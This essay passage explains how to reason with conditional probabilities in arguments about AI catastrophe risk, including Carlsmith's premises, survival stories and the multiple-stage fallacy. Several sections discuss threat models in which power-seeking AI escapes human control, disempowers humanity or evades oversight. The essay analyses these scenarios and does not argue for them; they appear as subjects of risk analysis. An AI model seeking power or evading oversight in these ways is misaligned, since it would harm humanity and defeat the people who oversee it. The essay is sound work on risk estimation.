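To find the probability of B given A, we ignore the 90 futures without AGI. Catastrophe follows in 2 of the other 10, which is 20%. But logic textbooks define "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", a reading that philosophers call the material conditional. That is true in 92 of the 100 futures:

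P(not A, or B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B given A)) = 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

Nearly all of the 92% comes from futures in which AGI doesn't arrive. If the chance of AGI by 2035 fell to 1%, the figure would rise to 99.2%, even though AGI would be no more dangerous than before. The material reading also gives a probability of 98% to the opposite claim, "If AGI arrives by 2035, there will be no catastrophe". The conditional probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe are 20% and 80%, which add up to 100% as they should.

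The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives another example. Someone is 90% sure that Sue won't get a job offer, and thinks there is only a 10% chance that she will decline if she gets one. On the material reading, "If they offer Sue the job, she will decline" is 91% likely, which is plainly not what this person believes.

Denying a material conditional has odd results too, because "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Anyone who rejects "If AGI arrives by 2035, it will cause a catastrophe" would then have to believe that AGI *will* arrive by 2035. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* makes the same point with "If God exists, all criminals will go to heaven", which people can deny without believing in God.

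The material reading works well in mathematics, and the philosopher H. P. Grice defended it for ordinary speech. He argued that a sentence like the one about Sue is true but misleading to say if she gets no offer. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the problem affects what people believe as well as what they say. Somebody who thinks AGI is unlikely by 2035 can consistently think that it would be safe if it came.

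Frank Ramsey proposed a better account in 1929, on which we judge "if A, then B" by adding A hypothetically to what we already believe and asking how likely B then is. Ernest Adams developed this into a theory in which the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A. David Lewis was the first to prove a surprising consequence, that no proposition has a probability that always equals the probability of B given A. Edgington (1986) likewise argues that asserting B on the supposition that A is never equivalent to asserting that some proposition is true. Philosophers still disagree about what "if" means, but a writer on risk can avoid the dispute by writing "given that AGI arrives by 2035, the probability of catastrophe is 20%".

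The confusion leads to wrong estimates when someone sets out a risk argument in formal logic and then assigns a probability to each premise. With the numbers above, the chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and causes a catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Someone who used 92% for the "if–then" premise would get 9.2%, more than four times the correct figure.

### Three errors

A writer who leaves an assumed date out of her conclusion needs to support that date. Suppose she is 90% confident that if AI companies fully automate their research by the end of 2028, governments will be unable to oversee them. She then tells a parliamentary committee that governments will be unable to oversee AI companies. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 slightly below 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%. Even at 30%, her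 argument justifies only 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% confidence in what she told the committee. Governments might be unable to oversee the companies for some other reason, but she would have to argue for that separately.

Adams proved a rule that helps show when detachment is safe. If an argument is valid, the uncertainty of its conclusion (100% minus its probability) can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. A writer who is 95% sure of the date and 90% sure of the conditional can therefore be at least 85% sure of the conclusion. For the writer at the committee, the uncertainties of 70% and 10% add up to 80%, so the rule guarantees only that her conclusion is at least 20% probable.

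**Denying the antecedent** is the error of concluding that the "then" clause of a conditional is false because the "if" clause is false. The argument "AGI is not near, so there is no risk" usually has this form. Its unstated premise is that there would be a risk if AGI were near, which leaves open whether there is a risk if AGI is not near. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a match will be cancelled if it rains, but all the players have flu, so it will be cancelled even if it doesn't rain.

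Even if AGI isn't near, it may still come later. The invented forecaster from the first section gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 and an 85% chance that it will arrive eventually, so most of her probability of AGI lies after 2035. Less capable AI could also do serious harm in the meantime. Someone who wants to reassure people can repair the argument by claiming that *only* AGI could cause a catastrophe and that AGI will not arrive before 2060. It then follows that AI will not cause a catastrophe before 2060, but they have to defend the claim that less capable AI could not cause one.

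Writers alarmed about AI risk make the same mistake when they argue, "If AGI were decades away, we would have time to prepare; it isn't, so we don't." This argument fails if adequate preparation takes two years and AGI is further away than that.

A risk estimated on the condition that AGI arrives by 2070 may not apply if AGI arrives by 2028, even though AGI that arrives by 2028 has also arrived by 2070. Adding detail to an "if" clause can change the answer completely. If you strike a match, it will probably light, but if you dip it in water and then strike it, it probably won't.

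Suppose someone gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2070, made up of 4% by the end of 2028 and 76% later. She thinks the risk of catastrophe is 60% if AGI comes by 2028, because nobody would be ready, and 10% if it comes later. Her risk given AGI by 2070 is then

(4% × 60% + 76% × 10%) ÷ 80% = 12.5%.

Quoting her 12.5% as the risk if AGI arrives in 2028 understates her estimate for that case by almost a factor of five. The 12.5% alone is compatible with any risk for 2028, from 0% to 100%, because she thinks AGI by 2028 is only a twentieth as likely as AGI by 2070.

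An early arrival isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, partly because the few companies now at the frontier could coordinate more easily than a larger number could later. Ajeya Cotra, however, thinks slower takeoffs probably go with later arrival. Because it is disputed whether early arrival goes with a slower or faster takeoff, a writer who needs the risk for 2028 has to estimate it for that year specifically.

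### A second timeline inside "AGI by 2030"

Cotra's remark comes from *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay she wrote for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, apparently in early 2026. The essay is about another common gap in risk arguments. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI now expect AGI very soon, but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. They can accept "AGI by 2030" and still reject "so whoever builds it will dominate the world by 2032", because the second claim also depends on how quickly that transformation happens.

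To bring it into the open, she asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months, then need only months, weeks or even days to create technology that would have taken humans centuries. Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI must also automate physical work such as making chips, so the same transformation would take years. She suspects most sceptics think AI would make research only modestly faster, or just stop it from slowing down.

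How fast physical technology advances matters a great deal for strategic dominance. Suppose a country is six months ahead in AI and the pace of physical technology triples. Its lead in weapons is then worth 18 months of ordinary progress, which is useful but hardly decisive. The same six months would give it a two-century lead only if physical technology advanced 400 times faster than before.

The length of the second timeline also depends on what people call AGI. Cotra says that those who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind, so they exaggerate the time from AGI to superintelligence. People could agree about every event in the story of Clerk, the office AI from the first section, and still disagree about whether AGI arrived with Clerk or 15 years later with good robots.

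Extinction may require a further milestone, which Cotra described in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). AI is self-sufficient if it could keep running and expanding without any human labour, including in mines, power stations and chip factories. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra gives this a better than even chance of happening within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they differ less about AI's mental abilities. Cotra recalls Lee saying that he wouldn't be surprised if, within ten years, AI were clever enough to be self-sufficient but lacked the bodies to do the physical work.

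Lee is cautious because of machines he has reported on, such as the small delivery robots that worked well on a university campus six years before the conversation. They seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to the 100 million or more cheap, durable robots he thinks AI would need. Cotra thinks today's robots mainly lack good brains, and she talks of millions of robots. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled production annually, they would have made 5 million after about nine years and 100 million after about thirteen, ignoring breakdowns. So a good part of the disagreement could be about how many robots AI needs, which has nothing to do with when AGI arrives. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might develop tiny self-replicating machines instead of robots, and she finds it hard to rule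 this out.

Cotra says self-sufficiency *seems* necessary for AI to cause full extinction. That is plausible for an AI that acts to preserve itself, but not for one that doesn't, or for a person who uses AI to make a plague. AI may also need less self-sufficiency to take control from humans than to cause extinction. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything, AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

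An argument from "AGI by 2030" to world domination in 2032 should state both steps. A writer might give a 40% chance that AI can do all the intellectual work of science by 2030 and, if it can, a 25% chance that it makes physical technology 400 times faster within two years. The chance of both is then only 10%. Someone who is calm about AGI because "robots take decades" also relies on a timeline for the second step, and has to defend the claim that it will be slow.

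### A contest and a paper

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays about AI (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Each essay had to address exactly one of two questions. The first was the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043. The second was the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe) from losing control of AGI, assuming that someone develops it by 2070. Someone with a good argument about the danger could therefore enter without a view on when AGI would arrive.

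The staff who judged the contest disagreed more about how dangerous AGI would be than about when it would arrive. Their estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Because the years differ, multiplying these estimates to get the chance that AGI arrives by 2043 and causes a catastrophe assumes that the risk is the same for arrival by 2043 as for arrival by 2070.

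The second question includes most parts of a complete conditional. It defines AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Including strategic tasks shortens the second timeline somewhat, because such a system could already do much of the work of gaining power. But the rules also allowed essays about related ideas such as "transformative AI", so two answers might be about different systems.

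Restricting the harm to loss of control makes a large difference to the estimated risk. One contest entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, estimated a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI by 2070, and a 12% chance of one from any cause related to AGI. Reporting the first number as "the risk from AGI" would leave out half of that risk.

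The question has no deadline for the catastrophe, so a takeover in 2300 would count. It also has no background conditions, so entrants presumably had to average over every treaty and safety programme they thought possible. That suits a funder who wants an overall estimate, but the answers are hard to use in an argument for a particular treaty.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use conditionals for a different purpose, to argue that AGI is dangerous whether or not developers align it with their own goals. If it is misaligned, it may take power from humanity, and if it is aligned, the people who control it may use it to dominate everyone else. Neither claim contains a date. The only timeline premise is a "realistic chance" of AGI soon enough to call for serious thought about the consequences. They say that readers who doubt that misaligned AGI would threaten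 a takeover can treat the arguments as conditional on that claim.

They also make the step from intelligence to power explicit, defining AGI as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans and separately asking readers to assume that it could dominate humanity. This is a fair way to examine what would follow, but the conclusion wouldn't necessarily apply to an AI that met their definition in 2030. That AI might outthink every scientist and still lack the factories or weapons to dominate anyone.

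In the later part of their argument, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some of today's alignment methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make misuse easier, because a more helpful AI is also more helpful to people with bad intentions. This is evidence about AGI only under another background condition, that developers train AGI in similar ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it plausible that systems like today's language models will direct future AGI robots. That is easier to believe of AGI in 2032 than of AGI in 2090.

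Unlike the contest, the paper doesn't require a probability. It can argue that the two risks conflict without one, but weighing them against each other would require one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call both risks "substantial", a word the contest's judges could have used for anything from 5% to 50%.

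## Calculating risk from a range of arrival dates

A conditional argument gives the risk of catastrophe on one supposition about when AGI arrives. Someone who spreads her probability over many dates needs a figure that takes account of all of them. She can get it by multiplying the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the risk if it arrives then, and adding up the results:

overall risk = sum over all periods of P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe given arrival in that period)

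The arrival probabilities come from a timeline, which can draw on surveys and forecasts. The periods can't overlap, and together with "never" they have to cover every possibility, so the probabilities add up to 100%. The conditional risks needn't add up to any particular total. "Never" adds nothing to the risk from AGI, because AGI can't cause a catastrophe if nobody builds it, although less capable AI still could.

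Suppose the invented forecaster from the first section expects safety research to improve, so that AGI becomes less dangerous the later it comes:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Risk if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
| 2036–2045 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2046–2070 | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| After 2070 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
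| Never | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 9.0% |

Her overall risk is 9%. Her risk given that AGI arrives is higher, about 10.6% (9 ÷ 85), because it excludes futures without AGI.

The 9% has no deadline, so it includes catastrophes in 2200. The top three rows add up to 7.5%, which is the risk from AGI that *arrives* by the end of 2045. The risk of a catastrophe by that date is lower, because some of those catastrophes would happen later. If she thinks that half the catastrophes from AGI built between 2036 and 2045 would happen after 2045, and that all those from earlier AGI would happen by then, the risk by the end of 2045 is 2 + 3 + 1.25 = 6.25%.

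A risk estimate can change greatly with its deadline, so a writer could make the same forecasters look relaxed or worried by choosing which year to cite. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100.

### Carlsmith's six premises

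In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) assigns a probability to each step of the argument that Hadshar reviews. He calls the dangerous systems "APS systems" because they have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware. He chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether he was right, and he says the main arguments don't depend on when the systems arrive.

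Two years later Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had superforecasters estimate the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also by Carlsmith, compares their answers with his. Every premise has to come true by 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
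| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
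| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six (product) | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith is very unsure of his 5% estimate. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regards the product as a lower bound, since AI could take over without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

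Only the first premise is about timelines. If a reader takes it as given, the risk is the product of the other five, which is 5.1% ÷ 0.65, or about 8%. This calculation uses the formula with only two periods, "by 2070" and "later or never". The later period adds nothing to the risk because a system that nobody can build before 2070 can't cause a catastrophe before then.

Carlsmith invites readers with other forecasts to replace his 65%, but the 8% may also need to change. It combines five probabilities that assume only that APS systems become feasible by 2070, and several of them would change if he knew the date. In explaining his 40% for premise 3, he mentions that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems became feasible in 2030, researchers would have had only nine years since his report, though the systems would also have longer to cause a disaster before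 2070. So two people who both give premise 1 a probability of 65% should not necessarily both use 8% if one expects the systems in the 2030s and the other in the 2060s.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. An earlier timeline alone can hardly explain the increase, because even certainty about premise 1 would raise the original product to only 8%.

Timelines explain even less of Carlsmith's disagreement with other people. The superforecasters thought APS systems *more* likely by 2070 than he did, but still arrived at a far lower risk, mainly because they doubted that misaligned systems would do enormous damage or go on to disempower everyone. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, considers 5% much too low. Soares's own figure is about 77% or more, from an 85% chance that the systems become feasible, a 95%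 chance that alignment is then hard, and a 95% chance of catastrophe after that. Adopting Soares's 85% alone would raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 6.7%. If Soares instead adopted Carlsmith's 65%, his estimate would drop to 59%. In either case, their estimates would still be more than fifty percentage points apart.

### Moving the dates and keeping the risks

In 2022 somebody started an online forecasting thread to find out how people think AI risk varies with the arrival date, which earlier surveys had apparently never asked. One participant gave a conditional risk and an arrival probability for each of five periods. The last two columns of this table show what happens if we keep the conditional risks and replace the arrival probabilities with much earlier, invented ones:

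| AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Participant's chance of arrival | Contribution | Invented chance of arrival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 30% | 18% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 40% | 22% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 20% | 10% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 54.5% |

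Under the invented timeline, the chance of AGI before 2040 rises from 37% to 70%, but the overall risk rises by only four percentage points. The overall risk is a weighted average of figures between 45% and 65%, so it must stay within that range under any timeline.

The risk from AGI that arrives before 2040, however, rises from about 21% to 40%. The invented timeline brings much of the danger forward without adding much to the total. Both figures are correct, but a writer who reports only the total will conclude that timelines hardly matter, and one who reports only the pre-2040 figure will conclude that the danger has nearly doubled. A person deciding how worried to be about humanity's future needs the total, while a government deciding what to do by 2040 needs the pre-2040 figure as well.

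The total barely changes because the participant thinks the risk depends only weakly on the date. He or she reached that view by dividing the good outcomes into three kinds. The participant gave a 10% chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in which case the date makes little difference, and a 20% chance that researchers solve it mainly through hard technical work. Extra years would probably help with that work, though they might come before researchers have the strong AI systems they most need to study. The remaining 20% covered success that depends heavily on governments and companies slowing AI down. Later arrival might allow more warnings, but it might also put less careful developers in the lead.

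Someone who thinks the risk depends more strongly on the arrival date would get a different result. If the five conditional risks were 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 5%, the overall risk would be about 28% under the participant's timeline and 48.5% under the invented one. So before people argue about whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, it is worth checking whether they think the risk differs much between those years.

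The participant also gave no separate probability that AGI never arrives. If 20 of the 38 percentage points assigned to dates after 2060 belonged to "never", the overall risk would fall by 9 points, to about 41%. Moving 20 points from 2040–2060 to 2025–2030 would change it by only 2 points. Because the conditional risks vary so little between periods, the total depends much more on whether AGI arrives than on when.

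### Why the risk might depend on the date

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) presents a simple model in which existential risk depends heavily on when superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field) arrives. McAleese guesses that the risk of an existential catastrophe would have been 50% if superintelligence had been built in 2022. In the model, each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so it is 40% for arrival in 2032, 20% for 2052 and roughly zero by 2072.

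Delaying superintelligence also adds risk in this model. McAleese borrows Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. A well-aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from the state risks, so the later it arrives, the longer humanity is exposed to them.

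A one-year delay therefore lowers the total risk if all the other dangers add less than one percentage point in that year. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from all natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year. New technologies such as synthetic biology could add far more. But a risk of one percentage point every year would come to about 63% over a century, so by McAleese's numbers, delay is safer unless the other dangers are extraordinarily large.

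The steady decline of one percentage point a year is the weakest assumption. McAleese expects research to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, but guesses that a growing number of researchers, and more relevant AI systems to study, will make up for it. A reader objected that getting from 2% to 1% would surely take longer than getting from 50% to 49%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. The shape of the curve affects the advice. If the risk instead fell by a fiftieth of its current level each year, it would still be 22% after forty years, and waiting one more year would remove less than half a point. Much smaller dangers from other sources would then be enough to outweigh the benefit of waiting.

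The same reader doubted that an aligned superintelligence would reduce every other risk to zero. Another reader pointed out that governments whose interests conflicted with such a system might go to war against it. If humanity would still face some of these dangers with an aligned superintelligence, waiting for one adds less risk than McAleese assumes.

Delay could also make AI itself more dangerous. Chips would keep getting cheaper and more plentiful during a long pause, so whoever resumed development could suddenly run far more powerful systems. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang. A war during the delay might also increase the risk from AI, while human cognitive enhancement might reduce it. Some of these effects raise the risk and others lower it, as with the arguments about takeoff and racing in earlier sections, and there are no reliable estimates of their size. A writer who claims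 that early AGI is more dangerous, or less, has to say which effects she thinks dominate.

The date with the lowest risk can also differ from the best date. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models how progress on safety reduces the risk over time, and concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He weighs catastrophe against what present people lose by waiting, so the best date in his model can be one at which the risk is still substantial. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not address which date would minimise existential risk, so it is not evidence that earlier AGI is safer.

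### Counting "never" as a way to survive

Carlsmith multiplies the steps that lead to disaster. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might survive, and treat a permanent failure to build powerful AI as one of them. They describe four:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
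- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

Humanity survives if any of these works, so the risk is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success once the ones before it have failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. For a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and for an optimist who gives each a 90% chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Modest disagreements about each survival story therefore lead to a huge disagreement about the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues overstate this disagreement when they say the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, because that ratio applies to destruction. The optimist's chance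 of survival is 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34%.

They make a similar mistake in their range for someone who gives every story between a 5% and a 25% chance. They put the risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴), since 24% would require a fifth layer of safety. Neither mistake affects their main conclusion, that it takes a lot of optimism to get the risk below 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, and then needs at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will succeed to bring the risk down to 5%.

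A technical plateau belongs in the row for "never". Cappelen and colleagues use a horizon of a few thousand years, so late arrival does not count as survival. A person might be 70% sure that no such AI will exist by 2100 and still give a technical plateau only a 5% chance. Cappelen and colleagues also say that familiar reasons for scepticism, such as a shortage of human-written training data, may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia. Anyone using the model to calculate the risk by 2100 has to replace "never" with "not by 2100" throughout, which makes both plateaus much more likely.

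A forecast should separate the chance of a ban from the chance of a technical barrier, because people can choose a ban. If a forecaster's overall risk estimate is low only because she expects a ban, the low figure is no reason to oppose one. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, makes this complaint about a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody would ever build superintelligent agents, including the possibility of a worldwide ban. Harms had to ask what period the 10% covered, and it turned out to run until the very distant future.

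### The dispute over multiplying premises

The blogger's estimate has five stages. Humanity avoids disaster if nobody builds the AI (10%), ordinary training makes it safe (70%), better alignment methods make it safe (70%), people shut it down after some near misses (60%), or it turns out to be unable to defeat us (20%). The remaining risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger calls even this figure insane and wants the world to do much more about it.

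Harms thinks the estimate is far too low and blames what Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. Nobody disputes that multiplying the probabilities is mathematically correct if each one correctly assumes that the earlier stages have happened. The disagreement is over whether people can supply such probabilities and what a list of stages leaves out.

One problem is that people don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have gone badly. Suppose there are three stages and two equally likely kinds of world. In a dangerous world each stage goes wrong with a 90% chance, and in a safe world each goes wrong with a 10% chance. Averaged over both, every stage has a 50% chance of going wrong, so a careless forecaster multiplies 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and gets 12.5%. But if the first stage goes wrong, we are probably in the dangerous world, and the chance for the next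 stage rises to 82%, then to 89% for the last one. The correct answer is

0.5 × 82% × 89% ≈ 36.5%,

almost three times as high. The premises in arguments about AI are often connected like this. Someone who learns that alignment was much harder than expected should probably also become less confident that people will correct the failures later.

People are also reluctant to give very high or very low probabilities, so multiplying across more stages tends to produce a lower result. Five stages at 80% each come to 33%, and ten come to 11%. A sceptic can therefore lower the estimated risk by adding stages to the path to disaster, and an alarmed writer can raise it by splitting survival into stages instead. Harms imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century, and who gives each year a reasonable-looking 99% without thinking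 about it individually. The result is a 63% chance of extinction.

The third objection is that a list of stages leaves out other routes to disaster. Harms mentions a human group that misuses an obedient AI, one hostile AI among many friendly ones that gets an unstoppable weapon, and a gradual loss of human influence without a single takeover. The blogger had counted misuse separately, at 8%, so anyone who quotes 2.6% as the risk from superintelligence leaves out the larger part of his estimate.

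*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which a catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions is enough. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding up the chances of separate routes to disaster can overstate the risk. If a writer lists ten routes and gives each an 8% chance, simply adding them gives 80%. Even if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is only 57%, because the sum counts futures with several disasters more than once. And if the true chance of each route is 2%, adding up ten exaggerations that each look small has turned a risk of less than 20% into one of 80%.

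The blogger replies that he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier ones had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things have to go right for an argument to work. Yudkowsky's "egregious" example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether frozen bodies could be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method. Carlsmith adds that estimating the conclusion directly, or using very few premises, can hide how many things the argument requires.

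Writing out the steps helps most by showing people where they disagree, and is much less useful for producing a reliable total. Without the six premises, nobody would know that Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree about damage and disempowerment. With only the two totals, 5% and 1%, they might have argued about timelines instead.

A forecaster can check an overall probability by estimating it in more than one way. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%, though he admits this proves little because he was already used to thinking in terms of six. The superforecasters' estimates are more revealing. They put the chance of all six premises together at 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Part of that gap may come from multiplying medians, which can mislead even when every individual is consistent,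 as the example of Ada, Ben and Cleo showed. Part may come from the bias that Harms describes. A writer who finds such a gap in her own estimates should publish both figures and explain which one she trusts.

Uncertainty about the inputs also raises the question of whether to report an average at all. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, combines ranges of values for each conditional probability and gets a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates considers such averages misleading and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. These two ways of reporting risk can differ a lot. If there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 30%, we probably live in the 1% world, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. Someone buying insurance should use the 6.8%. The split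 is more useful to a researcher, because finding out which world we live in would change the estimate so much.

### Joining one source's date to another's risk

The formula multiplies two numbers for each period, and it is easy to mismatch them, even when both come from the same group of forecasters. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then, and a 6% risk of existential catastrophe by 2200 *given AGI by 2070*. Multiplying 80% by 6% gives 4.8%, but this combines the chance of one kind of system arriving with the danger of another. Multiplying the 6% by the 40% chance of AGI instead gives 2.4%. That still isn't comparable with their 1% for Carlsmith's argument, which has a deadline of 2070 instead of 2200.

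The mismatch is harder to see when the numbers come from different sources. A writer might take the Metaculus median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", combine it with the 55% risk from the forecasting thread, and conclude that there is a 27% chance of catastrophe from AGI built by 2032. But the Metaculus question is about a system that passes four tests, one of which involves a model car, and nobody has claimed that a system that passes those tests would be 55% likely to destroy us. The definition behind the 55% is also unclear, since another participant in the thread had to ask which definition of AGI its questions used.

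Multiplying the average estimates from a group of experts can also give a different result from averaging their overall risks, because the people who expect AGI early may be the ones who consider it dangerous. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 50% risk if it comes, and another gives 10% and 2%. Their overall risks are 45% and 0.2%, which average 22.6%. Multiplying their average chance of AGI by 2040 (50%) by their average risk if it comes (26%) gives 13%.

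A writer doesn't have to produce every number herself. The imaginary paper's author, who is writing about controlling AI, could borrow the arrival probability derived from Alexander's forecast, which is at least 12.5% by the end of 2031 for a milestone close to her own. She can multiply it by her 20% risk of losing control if such AI first arrives between 2027 and 2035, and report an overall risk of at least 2.5% from AI that arrives by 2035. Before multiplying, she should check whether she would still say 20% if she believed Alexander's dates. If her 20% was an average weighted towards arrival in 2034, and she thinks arrival in 2029 would be much riskier, she has to raise it.

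## Moving from a conditional risk to a recommendation

Suppose a paper's author estimates a 20% chance that humans will lose control of their future if AI that outperforms the best scientists arrives by 2035. She also wants governments to begin inspecting AI companies now. Readers can accept her estimate and still reject the inspections. They may think that such AI is very unlikely by 2035, that inspectors would achieve nothing, that hospitals need the money more, or that governments could start in 2033 and lose nothing. To answer them, she needs to estimate how likely such AI is by 2035, how inspections would affect the risk, how much they would cost, and what would be lost by waiting.

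Sarma and colleagues think officials make little use of forecasts partly because forecasters leave out the effects of policy. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how timelines would move under different investment or diplomatic policies. Even then, a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may make different choices, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

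### A break-even probability

The author can calculate how likely early arrival has to be for inspections to be worth their cost. Suppose governments would otherwise wait until 2036, and inspections from 2027 to 2035 would cost $10 billion. If the AI arrives in that period, inspections lower the risk of losing control from 20% to 18%. She puts the damage from losing control at $10 trillion, less than a tenth of what the world produces in a year. This is far too low for a permanent loss of control, but she uses it so that her recommendation doesn't depend on enormous stakes.

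If the AI arrives by 2035, inspections are worth 2% × $10 trillion = $200 billion. If it doesn't, they are worth nothing in this example. They break even when

probability of arrival by 2035 × $200 billion = $10 billion,

which gives a probability of 5%. Her own estimate, derived from Scott Alexander's forecast, is at least 12.5%, so the expected benefit is at least $25 billion and she can recommend inspections. Her scope statement asked readers to accept a 10% chance. On these numbers she could ask for only 5%.

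The result is very sensitive to the other inputs:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Inspections lower the risk by only 0.2 percentage points | 50% |
| Inspections also slow useful research, for a total cost of $50 billion | 25% |
| Both of these | 250%, so never worth it |
| Losing control does $1,000 trillion of damage | 0.05% |

A tenfold error in estimating the effect of inspections matters as much as a tenfold error in estimating the chance of early arrival, yet writers on AI risk argue far more about when AGI will arrive. Inspections could even raise the risk, for example by driving development to less careful countries. A 10% chance of raising the risk by 18 percentage points would cancel out a 90% chance of lowering it by 2 points.

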